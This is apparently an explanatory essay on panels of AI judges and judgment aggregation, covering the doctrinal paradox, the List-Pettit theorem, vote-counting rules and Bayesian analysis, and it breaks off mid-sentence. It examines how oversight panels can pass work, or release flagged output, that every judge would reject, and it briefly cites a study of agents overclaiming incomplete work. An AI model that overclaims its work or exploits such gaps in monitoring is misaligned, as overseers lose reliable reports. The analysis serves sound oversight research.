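# When a panel of AI judges reports a verdict none of its members holds

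## Panels of AI judges and the ways a verdict can belong to none of them

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work, usually the output of another AI system, and returns a verdict, a score or a probability. A panel is a group of judges that evaluate the same item, and an aggregation rule combines their answers into an aggregate verdict. Researchers and companies use panels to grade AI systems, label training data and check products in use. Sometimes the aggregate verdict is one that no judge on the panel gave or would give.

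Suppose three models grade a chatbot's answer to a tax question, and the answer passes only if it is accurate, complete and clear. One model marks it down only for a factual error, another only for leaving out an exception, and the third only for unclear wording. Each model would therefore fail the answer. But the system takes a majority vote on each criterion, and the answer wins every vote two to one, so the system reports a pass.

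Working systems use both parts of this example, the majority vote on each criterion and the requirement that every criterion pass. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading framework in which five models vote on each criterion and a strict majority decides it. The work passes if the total weight of the criteria it met reaches a threshold. With the threshold at the maximum, this is the tax example with five judges instead of three. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, does require every criterion to pass, but it uses one judge, so the result cannot depart from that judge's own marks. Close votes are common enough to matter. In the *AsymmetryZero* experiments, juries of large models split three to two on about 9% of criterion decisions, and juries of small models on about 31%.

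### Why overseers use panels

The overseer is the person or system that acts on the panel's result and cannot easily check the item directly, often because there is too much to check. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models, which produced more output than the medical experts could score, so a jury of three models from different companies scored all of it. The jury's scores generally agreed well with a set of 300 expert scores, although the three models were consistently stricter. This is a modest example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Proposed solutions give part of the checking to other AI systems while a person keeps the final say.

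Single judges have biases, although using one is cheaper than using three. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists a preference for the judge's own output and for certain styles, and sensitivity to the order of the answers. It credits the idea of a panel to a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues. In that paper, a group of smaller models from different families agreed with human judgements more closely than one large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost. Judges also differ in how leniently they score. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five models score the same answers to a reasoning benchmark and found differences of up to 8.2 percentage points.

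Microsoft's test of how well AI systems read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files has a well-documented panel. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) had experts break each reference answer into small claims, about 45 per question in the professional-work part of the test. Three judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) decide separately whether a response states each claim, and a claim passes if at least two judges find it there. The judges do not see the source file, because the experts have already verified the claims. Even on this narrow task the judges differ a good deal, with Claude passing 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. Shaik and colleagues measured how well the judges agree with one another but not with human graders, so the figures show which judge is stricter but not which is right.

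Panels also label training data. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, so that the other model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used several language models to annotate the preference data for its reward models. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, instead trained a statistical model to combine the scores of judges with different rubrics. With either method, a label that no judge would have given can enter training and shape what the next model does.

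In deployed products, the pressing problem may be false alarms. MagicSchool sells AI tools that millions of teachers use. Its AI judges had flagged 140,000 failures over six months, but when the company had a second model review them, it did not confirm 94%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy, which included softer rubrics and an unusual panel made up of one model answering the same question up to five times. The panel returns a fail only if every run returns a fail.

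### Majority, median, mean and the jury theorem

Other panels mostly report the majority, the median or the mean. The majority is the answer that more than half of the judges gave. The median is the middle score when the scores are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If three judges give an essay 1, 4 and 5, the median is 4 and the mean is 3.3. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, normally takes the median of three judges' scores. If one of the judges has the same developer as the model being tested, the benchmark excludes that judge and takes the mean of the other two scores.

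The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, which *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) restates for juries. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that every judge has the same competence, meaning the same probability p of answering correctly, that p is greater than one half, and that the judges err independently of one another. Then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the panel (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1. With three judges the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

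p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent judges are each right with probability p = 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. If p is below one half, a larger panel is right less often.

Language models may not make errors independently when they act as judges. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed three-model juries from the five best of sixteen small judges, each about 89% accurate. If equally accurate judges erred independently, a majority vote would be almost 97% accurate. The juries gained only 0.06%, so their errors must have fallen mostly on the same items. *JuryProbe* (2026) is motivated by the same concern, that correlated errors make agreement among judges weaker evidence than it looks.

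### Four cases

The jury theorem concerns a single yes-or-no question, where a majority verdict always has supporters on the panel. A panel can reach a verdict that none of its members holds only if the judges answer several linked questions, score on a numerical scale, or talk to one another. These conditions produce four cases, which an overseer should not interpret the same way.

In the tax example, the system reports that the answer passes, but an overseer who consulted any one of the three AI judges would hear that it fails.

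Each part of the result can also have majority support even though no judge accepts the whole. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the standard example, in which three judges in a court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Most of them think there was a valid contract, most think the defendant broke it, and most think the defendant is not liable. One judge does find the defendant liable, but no judge accepts all three majority findings together.

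A long score sheet can also match none of its judges' own sheets without containing a contradiction. On the Office Comprehension Benchmark, Claude and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 11.1% of claims, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 14.0%, and Claude and Gemini on 22.0%. These rates imply that Gemini stood alone against the other two on about 12% of claims, Claude on nearly 10%, and GPT-5.4 on less than 2%. On a response with 45 claims, Gemini would be outvoted five or six times on average, Claude about four times, and GPT-5.4 less than once. Whenever each judge has been outvoted at least once, the final sheet matches none of the three. This is much less serious than a pass that all the judges would refuse, because at least two judges agree with every line of the sheet.

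An average can be a number that no judge reported. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, takes the mean of nine ratings on a five-point scale, with three judges each rating three qualities. A mean of 3.67 is an ordinary result on such a scale, but a mean is harder to interpret when the numbers stand for verdicts. If two judges enter 1 for "correct" and one enters 0, the mean is 0.67, although no judge said that the answer was two-thirds correct.

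If three judges give a claim probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95%, their mean is 75%. Whether that mean is a good forecast depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the claims that a calibrated judge gives 70%, about 70% turn out to be true.

In the remaining case, the verdict emerges only after the judges read one another's reasoning. In the debate procedure that Laddha and colleagues tested, three models first give independent verdicts, then criticise one another's reasoning and revise their own for up to five rounds. The final verdict can be one that no model gave at the start. By then the judges do support it, at least in what they write. Whether it counts as theirs depends on whether we use their independent answers or their revised ones.

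### What it means for a model to hold a verdict

Settling such questions requires a definition that an overseer can apply. A judge holds a verdict if it gives that answer most often to that exact question when answering alone, before seeing any other judge's answer.

The words "most often" are needed because a language model does not always give the same answer twice. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software normally picks among them at random according to those probabilities, so a single run may not produce the model's usual answer. How often this happens varies widely. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete pieces of agent work eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted the gap. All eight answers agreed for 91.1% of the items, and a single answer matched the most frequent one 97.7%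 of the time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of responses to 50 prompts ten times each, and its answers differed on 10 of the prompts even at a setting that should remove most of the randomness.

Other judges were less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models changed their verdict about 14% of the time on average, and one of them 56% of the time on a single reasoning question. Qwen 3, the steadiest judge on the chatbot test MT-Bench in *Rating Roulette* (2025), gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. These rates come from different tasks and counting methods, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that asking each judge once is usually enough on clear items but unreliable on close ones.

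An aggregation rule can overturn a model's verdict even when that model is the only one on the panel. Suppose MagicSchool's judge would fail a certain response in 80% of runs, so its own verdict is "fail", but the panel reports a fail only if all five runs return one. If the runs are independent, this happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the panel reports a pass about two times in three. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want analysts to see only stable failures first, and they keep a record of the split cases. An overseer who doesn't know the rule may think the judge approved the response, when a pass means only that the response didn't fail on every run.

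The words "that very question" matter for the tax example because nobody asked the models for an overall verdict. Each model marked one criterion as failed, and by the rules of the exercise it should therefore fail the answer. But a model that objects to the wording might well call the answer good enough if asked. The example shows a pass that conflicts with every judge's marks. Until someone asks each judge separately for an overall verdict, it is only an inference that every judge would reject the answer.

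Even a verdict that a judge holds may not match what might be called the model's belief. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, just before each scored a news summary. They trained simple classifiers, or probes, to predict expert ratings from those activations. In most cases the probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. The gap was widest for fluency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemma's reported scores had an agreement of −0.42 with the experts' ratings, and the probe's predictions had 0.56.

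The probes learned from the experts' ratings, so their success means that Gemma's activations contained information from which those ratings could be predicted. It does not show that Gemma formed the same opinion as the experts and then reported a different one. The rubric may also partly explain why Gemma's answers differed from the experts' ratings, since it told the judges to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Still, the result is a good reason to define "holds" by what a judge answers, which an overseer can observe by asking repeatedly, and to treat what the model represents internally as a separate question.

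## Majority votes on linked questions

In the tax example, the marks for accuracy, completeness and clarity settle whether the answer passes. Legal scholars studied links of this kind long before anyone assembled a panel of AI judges. The breach-of-contract case comes from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American law professors who wrote about such courts in the 1980s and 1990s. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the votes as follows:

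| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The court can decide in two ways, which give opposite results from the same opinions. In the conclusion-based procedure, each judge reaches an overall verdict and the court counts only those verdicts, so the defendant wins by two votes to one. In the premise-based procedure, the court votes on each question separately and derives the overall verdict from the results. A majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, so the defendant loses.

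*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had "no clear understanding" of how a court should proceed here. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives a real case of the problem, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to reopen the trial if the confession was coerced and also affected the outcome.

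The problem has two names. Kornhauser's term, the doctrinal paradox, means that the two procedures can give opposite verdicts on the same votes. Philip Pettit's term, the discursive dilemma, refers to the bottom row of the table, where "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" each have majority support although they cannot all be true. Mongin (2012) distinguishes between the two. The difference matters for AI panels because a system that uses only one procedure never reports a contradiction. An overseer who reads that an answer passed because it met every criterion can't tell from this whether a vote on the overall question would have gone the other way.

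In the court case, at least, Judge 3 supports the premise-based verdict, for exactly the two reasons that won the vote.

### Three criteria and no supporter

With a third criterion, the last supporter can disappear. List and Pettit imagine a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each employee will agree if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each of the three points, and yet every employee opposes the sacrifice. The tax example has the same pattern:

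| | Accurate? | Complete? | Clear? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The premise-based procedure passes the answer, although every model's own marks fail it.

This result cannot occur with two criteria on a panel with an odd number of judges. If a majority passes the answer on the first criterion and a majority passes it on the second, the two majorities together have more members than the panel, so at least one judge belongs to both and therefore accepts the answer.

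Three criteria are always enough, as one can see by counting the failing marks. Let the panel have n judges, where n is odd and at least three. If every judge is to reject the answer, each must fail it on at least one criterion, which makes at least n failing marks in all. But a criterion survives the vote only if it has at most (n − 1)/2 failing marks. With k criteria, then, the panel can pass an answer that every judge rejects only if

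k(n − 1)/2 ≥ n

For k = 2 the left side is n − 1, which is one less than needed. For k = 3 it is 3(n − 1)/2, which is at least n for every panel of three or more. The votes can be arranged by dividing the judges into three groups as equal in size as possible and having each group object to a different criterion. Five judges divide into groups of two, two and one, and every criterion still passes by at least three votes to two.

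The same argument applies to rubrics that don't require every criterion. Suppose an answer passes if it meets at least three of four equally weighted criteria. If the three models mark the first three criteria as in the table and all mark the fourth as failed, each model counts two criteria met and rejects the answer. The panel's count is three, so the panel passes it. Whether this can happen therefore depends on how many criteria an answer must meet. If it needs only two, then for any two criteria the panel passes, at least one judge passed both and so accepts the answer.

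When an answer must pass every criterion, a panel can pass an answer that every judge would fail, but it can fail an answer only if a majority of judges would. The panel fails an answer only when a majority fails it on the same criterion, and every judge in that majority rejects the answer. This is awkward for safety checks. Suppose three judges screen an output for three kinds of harm, and the system blocks it if the panel finds any of them. If each judge finds a different kind, each is outvoted, and the system releases an output that all three would have blocked.

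The opposite can happen when meeting one criterion is enough. If an answer counts as correct when it matches any of three accepted solutions, each judge may see a match with a different one. No solution then gets a majority, so the panel rejects an answer that every judge accepts.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with any other rule of a very broad kind would not avoid the problem. Their theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate claims, P and Q, together with the compound claim "P and Q" and its negation. In the court case, P is "there was a valid contract", Q is "the defendant broke it", and "P and Q" amounts to "the defendant is liable". The theorem places four conditions on the aggregation rule.

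Universal domain requires the rule to work for every possible combination of the judges' opinions, as long as each judge's own verdicts are complete and consistent.

Anonymity means that only the opinions count and not whose they are. If two models swap all their answers, the result stays the same.

Systematicity requires that the panel's verdict on a claim depend only on the judges' verdicts on that claim, and that the same rule apply to every claim. If six of nine votes are enough to establish that there was a contract, six of nine must also be enough to establish liability.

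The last condition requires the panel's output to meet the same logical standards as the judges' own verdicts. The output must be complete, meaning that for each claim the panel accepts either the claim or its negation, and consistent, meaning that it never accepts both. It must also be deductively closed, so the panel must accept whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

No aggregation rule for two or more judges satisfies all four conditions. The proof builds on the court table. Suppose the number of judges is odd. The first accepts both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. Any others come in pairs, with one judge accepting both claims and the other rejecting both. Then P, Q and "not both" have the same number of supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that equal numbers must have equal effects, so the panel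 must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it did not accept. With an even number of judges, a similar arrangement gives "P and Q" and its negation equal support, so the panel must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

Majority voting satisfies the first three conditions and fails the fourth. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds or unanimity rule. Giving up anonymity hardly helps. According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that the remaining conditions then allow only dictatorships, in which the panel always adopts one fixed judge's verdicts. Systematicity is the condition most open to dispute, and List and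 Pettit themselves call it the more controversial one. A rubric is built on the idea that the overall verdict differs in kind from the criteria.

### Scores and other many-valued judgments

Many panels return scores instead of yes-or-no marks, but this does not remove the difficulty. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) proved a similar theorem for questions whose answers can be numbers, grades, probabilities or categories. The theorem applies to what they call non-simple problems, in which some set of three or more answers is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed.

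Suppose a judge scores an essay's accuracy and clarity from 1 to 5 each, and the total must be their sum. An accuracy of 4, a clarity of 3 and a total of 8 are inconsistent, but any two of them are compatible, so the problem is non-simple. If the judge reports only a percentage and the corresponding letter grade, every contradiction is between two answers, so the problem is simple. The theorem is likely to apply whenever one score depends on two or more others, as an overall score usually does.

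Theorem 1 of the paper states that no aggregation rule for a non-simple problem satisfies all of six conditions. Three familiar ones require the rule to accept every combination of consistent evaluations (universality), return a consistent evaluation (collective rationality) and treat the judges equally (anonymity). A fourth, issuewise independence, keeps the first half of systematicity, so the panel's clarity score must depend only on the judges' clarity scores. But it allows a different rule for each question, such as a median for clarity and a mean for accuracy.

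The other two conditions are new. Pairwise neutrality applies when a panel splits into two camps, each with its own complete score sheet. If the first camp's sheet wins, that camp must still win after the two camps swap sheets, so the rule cannot favour a sheet for its content. Reinforcement monotonicity means that the panel's result does not change if one judge replaces their own sheet with that result.

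Averaging shows why the theorem needs its last condition, reinforcement monotonicity. When a total is the sum of its parts, the mean of the totals always equals the sum of the parts' means, so averaging gives consistent results in the essay example. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging because averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If one judge gives 10 and another 20, the mean is 15, but if the first judge then moves to 15, the mean rises to 17.5. When the overall score is a product of the parts, averaging is no longer consistent.

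Dietrich and List regard the first three conditions and pairwise neutrality as hard to give up. They are less attached to reinforcement monotonicity and issuewise independence. They ask why a panel should answer one question without considering the judges' answers to the questions it depends on. But those two conditions protect a panel against judges who misreport their scores to influence the result.

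### Ways out and what each costs

Most rubrics already have the panel vote on the premises first, which always gives a consistent result if the criteria are logically independent of one another. But the panel can then overrule a unanimous opinion about the overall verdict, as in the tax example. A panel could add a rule that a unanimous overall verdict stands. However, Philippe Mongin proved in 2008, as List reports in the 2009 review, that for a certain class of problems only a dictatorship can respect unanimity on every claim while settling each basic claim by its own separate vote.

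The result also depends on how the designer divides up the rubric. Suppose someone merges "complete" and "clear" into a single criterion, "complete and clear". Models 2 and 3 now both fail the answer on that criterion, so it fails by two votes to one and the answer fails overall, even though no model's judgment of completeness or clarity has changed. Few people who write rubrics would expect an editorial choice to reverse a verdict. When an overseer compares panels that use differently divided rubrics, any differences may come from the rubrics rather than the judges. Whether the premise-based verdict is more likely to be true depends on the judges' competence.

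Counting only the conclusions guarantees that a majority of the judges hold the overall verdict. The tax answer fails by three votes to none. But the panel then has no collective reasons to give, and if the developer asks what was wrong with the answer and the judges vote on each criterion, they will find no fault. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, argue that this procedure only delays the problem, because someone may ask for the reasons later or put a related question to the same group. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. A panel of AI judges that rules on one case after another could get into the same position.

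A third way is to take the questions in a fixed order. The panel decides each by majority vote unless its earlier decisions imply a result, which it then accepts. In the tax example, if the overall verdict comes last, the answer passes, as it does under the premise-based procedure. If the overall verdict comes first, the answer fails unanimously. The panel then finds it accurate and complete by majority vote, so it has to conclude that the answer is unclear, although two of the three models found it clear. If accuracy comes last instead, the panel has to conclude that the answer is inaccurate. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which criterion the answer fails. List points out that this dependence on order can be a virtue when some questions are more basic than others, as constitutional questions are in law.

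The panel can also require more than a majority and leave a question open when neither side has enough votes. The threshold that guarantees consistency depends on the largest set of verdicts that are contradictory together but become consistent if any one is removed. If that set has k verdicts, each verdict needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the judges. Any k groups of that size share at least one judge, who would have to hold all k contradictory verdicts. In the court case, k is 3, so the threshold is two thirds. In the tax example, "accurate", "complete", "clear" and "fails" form such a set of four, so the threshold is three quarters.

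On a panel of three, both thresholds require unanimity. The tax panel would report that the answer fails and leave all three criteria open, which fairly describes the models' judgments, but the court would decide nothing. Long rubrics make this problem worse. With 45 criteria that must all be met, any panel of up to 46 judges would need unanimity, so a single outlier could keep any question open.

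Another approach picks the consistent set of verdicts closest to the judges' own. The usual measure counts the verdicts on which a set differs from each judge's and adds up the counts. In the tax example, a sheet that passes the answer on every criterion and overall differs from each of the three models' sheets in two places, for a total of six. Each model's own sheet differs from each of the other two in two places, for a total of four, and no consistent sheet has a lower total. The panel therefore fails the answer, and a tie-break decides which criterion it fails.

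But this result depends on counting the overall verdict as one of the differences. If the measure counts only the criteria, the all-pass sheet has three differences and each judge's own sheet has four, so the answer passes. Although the method appears neutral between premises and conclusions, the choice of measure decides between them in this example. A related rule adopts whichever complete sheet the most judges submitted. Its result is always consistent, but on a long rubric every judge may submit a different sheet.

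The last way to avoid inconsistent verdicts depends on the judges' opinions, not on the rule. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls the judges' verdicts unidimensionally aligned if the judges can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. If the number of judges is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every question. The panel's verdicts are therefore the same as that judge's, and they are consistent because that judge's are. Dietrich and List give a version for scores, in which the same judge gives the median score on every question if, for any two judges, one scores at least as high as the other on every question.

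AI judges may come close to this when they differ mainly in strictness. On the Office Comprehension Benchmark, Claude was the most lenient judge and Gemini the strictest. If the more lenient judges had passed every claim that a stricter judge passed, Claude and GPT-5.4 would have disagreed on 9.9% of claims, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 11.9%, and Claude and Gemini on 21.8%. The actual rates were at most about two percentage points higher. Strictness therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, and because GPT-5.4 is in the middle, the panel's majority verdict nearly always matches GPT-5.4's.

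That is reassuring about consistency, but it makes the panel less useful. If the judges lined up perfectly, the overseer could drop Claude and Gemini and get the same result for less money. Changing the voting rule can't create this alignment. The overseer can only check the votes for it, and it may hold for one kind of task and fail for another.

### How often majorities contradict themselves

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2001) calculated the probability of contradictory majorities in cases like the court's. If three judges decide independently and each of the four possible combinations of answers is equally likely, the probability is about 9.4%. It rises to 21.6% with eleven judges and approaches 25% in very large groups.

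Small changes in the judges' probabilities can change these numbers greatly. If the probability that a judge accepts both premises is 26% instead of 25%, and the probability of accepting neither is 24%, the probability of a contradiction rises towards 100% as the group grows, reaching 61% with 1,501 judges. A different change of a point or two makes it fall towards zero. In a large group, the result depends on whether a typical judge has a more than 50% chance of accepting each premise but a less than 50% chance of accepting both.

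The same method works for the tax example. Three models can mark three criteria in 512 ways. In 42 of these (8.2%), the panel passes an answer that at least two models reject, and in 6 (1.2%), it passes an answer that all three reject.

Real rubrics are often longer, and judges pass most criteria. Suppose that each of three judges passes each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the other judges and criteria. With three criteria, there is only a 0.3% chance that the panel passes an answer that every judge rejects. The chance rises to 13% with ten criteria and 31% with twenty. A longer list makes each judge more likely to object to something, but the judges rarely object to the same criterion. Adding judges has the opposite effect, because at least one is then likely to accept the whole answer. With ten criteria and eleven judges, the chance that all eleven reject it is below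 1%.

Language models' errors often coincide, so it is a poor assumption that they judge independently. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let the judges' underlying tendencies be related in any way and assume only that the random noise in each judge's answers is independent. This fits language models fairly well, since they may share training data while the software picks each answer's words separately. Liu and Xia proved that, under mild conditions, the worst-case probability of a contradiction behaves in one of four ways as the number of judges, n, grows: it is zero, it shrinks exponentially, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or it does not shrink towards zero. The result is about large panels and offers little guidance for a panel of three or five.

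Kopecky and Betz used simulations to find out which groups are most at risk of reaching inconsistent majority verdicts. They generated sets of arguments linking 20 propositions and gave 51 simulated agents beliefs consistent with all the arguments. The agents then voted on each proposition separately, and they checked whether the majority's verdicts were consistent with each other. They ran this more than 10,000 times for groups that varied in diversity, and more than 10,000 times for groups that varied in polarisation.

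Diversity here is the probability that two agents drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different clusters of opinion. A group that splits evenly into three clusters has a diversity of about 0.67. Polarisation is highest when the group consists of two camps that agree internally and disagree with each other about everything. The table shows how often the majority's verdicts were consistent:

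| Value of the measure | Consistent, by diversity | Consistent, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Kopecky and Betz attribute the pattern to cluster size. In a homogeneous or sharply polarised group, one large cluster can decide most of the votes, and the verdicts its members share are consistent because each member's own views are consistent. In a diverse group, no cluster is large enough to do this, so a different set of agents makes up the majority on each proposition. Adding arguments did not reduce the risk of inconsistent majority verdicts, and in the most diverse groups it increased that risk.

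The percentages do not carry over to AI panels, because Kopecky and Betz deliberately sampled the full range of diversity, and 20 densely linked propositions are a harder test than a rubric with one overall verdict. But the direction of the effect is a concern for panel builders, who are usually advised to combine models from different developers so that the models do not all make the same mistakes. If this works and the models' opinions really do differ, contradictory majorities become more likely.

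No one appears to have published a count of how often panels of language models pass work that every member's own marks would fail. Liu and Xia observed in 2021 that a shortage of data had held back empirical studies of the paradox even for human groups, since courts and similar bodies decide few cases and often keep the votes private. AI panels, by contrast, can judge thousands of items and record every vote.

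The agreement rates that researchers usually publish don't show how often a panel passes an answer that every judge would reject. Suppose a panel of three passes an answer on three criteria, each by two votes to one. If the same model dissented every time, the other two accept the whole answer. If a different model dissented each time, none of them does. The agreement rate on each criterion is the same either way. The result depends on which judge dissents and in which direction. The Office Comprehension Benchmark figures imply that Claude failed a claim that Gemini passed only about once in a thousand claims. If a response had to pass on every claim, that panel would rarely pass one that all three judges' marks rejected, because Claude would accept nearly everything that the other two accepted. A panel of equally strict judges with unrelated objections could do so on a tenth of its items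 or more.

To measure the rate, an overseer needs each judge's mark on each criterion for each item. A team that can count three-to-two splits, as *AsymmetryZero* does, already has these marks. The overseer applies the panel's rule to the majority marks and then to each judge's marks alone, and counts the items that the panel passes but no single judge does. This count is best reported as a share of all the panel's passes, since those are the verdicts the overseer would act on, and separately for rubrics of different lengths.

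Such a count relies on verdicts inferred from the judges' marks, so for each item it flags, the overseer should also ask each judge the overall question separately, several times, without showing the criteria.

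## How likely the verdict that every judge rejects is to be true

When a panel passes an answer that every judge's own marks would fail, the overseer has to decide whether to believe the panel's verdict or the judges' individual verdicts. The overseer can treat the marks as evidence and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate the probability that the answer meets the criteria.

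In a simple model, an answer meets each criterion with prior probability 1/2, independently of the others. Every judge marks every criterion correctly with the same probability p, whether or not the answer meets it. Mistakes are independent, both between judges and between one judge's marks on different criteria.

### Two overseers and one panel

In the tax example, two models marked the answer as accurate and one marked it as inaccurate. If the answer is accurate, two judges were right and one was wrong, and those three marks had probability p²(1 − p). If it is inaccurate, they had probability p(1 − p)². Both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the answer is accurate is

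p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p

The unfavourable mark cancels a favourable one, which leaves the overseer with the equivalent of a single favourable mark. The same holds for completeness and clarity, so the answer meets all three criteria with probability p³. This exceeds one half only if p is above the cube root of 1/2, about 0.794. If p is 0.8, the probability is 0.512, so the pass that no judge's marks support is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

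A second overseer sees only the three overall verdicts, all of them "fail". Each judge fails an answer unless it marks all three criteria as met. With p = 0.8, a judge does this for a fully satisfactory answer with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and so rejects it with probability 0.488. All three judges reject it with probability 0.488³, or 0.116. Worse answers attract unanimous rejection more often:

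| Criteria the answer meets | Share of answers | One judge rejects | All three reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.488 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.872 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.992 | 0.976 |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding the results gives 0.725, the overall probability of three rejections. The top row contributes 0.0145 of this. The second overseer therefore puts the probability that the answer meets every criterion at 0.0145/0.725, or about 0.02.

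Neither overseer has made a mistake. Out of 100,000 answers, the three judges would unanimously reject about 72,500, and about 1,450 of those (2%) would meet every criterion. But only 307 of the rejected answers would match the tax example, where each judge makes one objection and each objection is to a different criterion. About 157 of these, or 51%, would meet every criterion. The second overseer can't distinguish the 307 from the rest. The first overseer would learn nothing more from the three rejections, because they follow from the marks that overseer has already seen.

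The two conclusions differ even more when the judges are more competent. With p = 0.9, the overseer who sees the marks gives the verdict a probability of 0.729, and the one who sees only the rejections gives it 0.003.

The prior matters as much as the judges do. If a share q of answers meets each criterion, a two-to-one vote in favour raises its probability to

qp / [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

The next table keeps p at 0.8 and varies q:

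| Prior for each criterion | All three met, before any votes | After seeing the marks | After seeing only three rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 73.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 92.1% | 31.2% |

In every row, the marks raise the probability that the answer is good, and the bare rejections lower it. If the system being graded usually does well, the overseer should be far more than 51% confident in the panel's pass.

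A panel can also pass an answer on very different amounts of evidence. With p = 0.8 and a prior of 1/2, an answer that all three judges passed on every criterion meets them all with probability 0.95. If each of five judges rejects an answer that the panel passes, and they raise as few objections as possible, two criteria pass by three votes to two and one by four to one. The probability that the answer meets every criterion is then 0.63, because the four-to-one vote is stronger evidence than a three-to-two vote.

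### Which procedure is right more often

A panel's designer has to choose a procedure before seeing any votes, so they need to know how it performs over all answers, including the many on which the two procedures agree. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) examines this for human committees. A short version of that work, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a dean who grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The dean can count votes on each quality (the premise-based procedure) or on tenure itself (the conclusion-based procedure). The model is the one above with two criteria, any odd number of voters and any prior.

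Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish between reaching the right verdict and reaching it for the right reasons, which requires being right about both qualities, teaching and research. On the second standard, the premise-based procedure always does at least as well. If a majority of voters are each right about both qualities, then a majority is right about each quality. The reverse doesn't hold, since different voters can make up the two majorities. For the three-criterion panel with p = 0.8, the majority is right on any one criterion with probability 0.896 and on all three with probability 0.896³, or 72%. The probability that a majority of judges are each right on all three criteria is only 52%.

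On the first standard, the conclusion-based procedure sometimes does better. A judge who overlooks an answer's factual error but wrongly faults its wording still rejects it correctly. Such rejections are possible only when the answer is bad, and they are most common when judges make many mistakes. Bovens and Rabinowicz accordingly find that the conclusion-based procedure does better when the committee is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates deserve tenure. In most other cases the premise-based procedure is more accurate.

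For the three-judge panel with p = 0.8 and a prior of 1/2, the difference in overall accuracy is small, but the errors are of different kinds:

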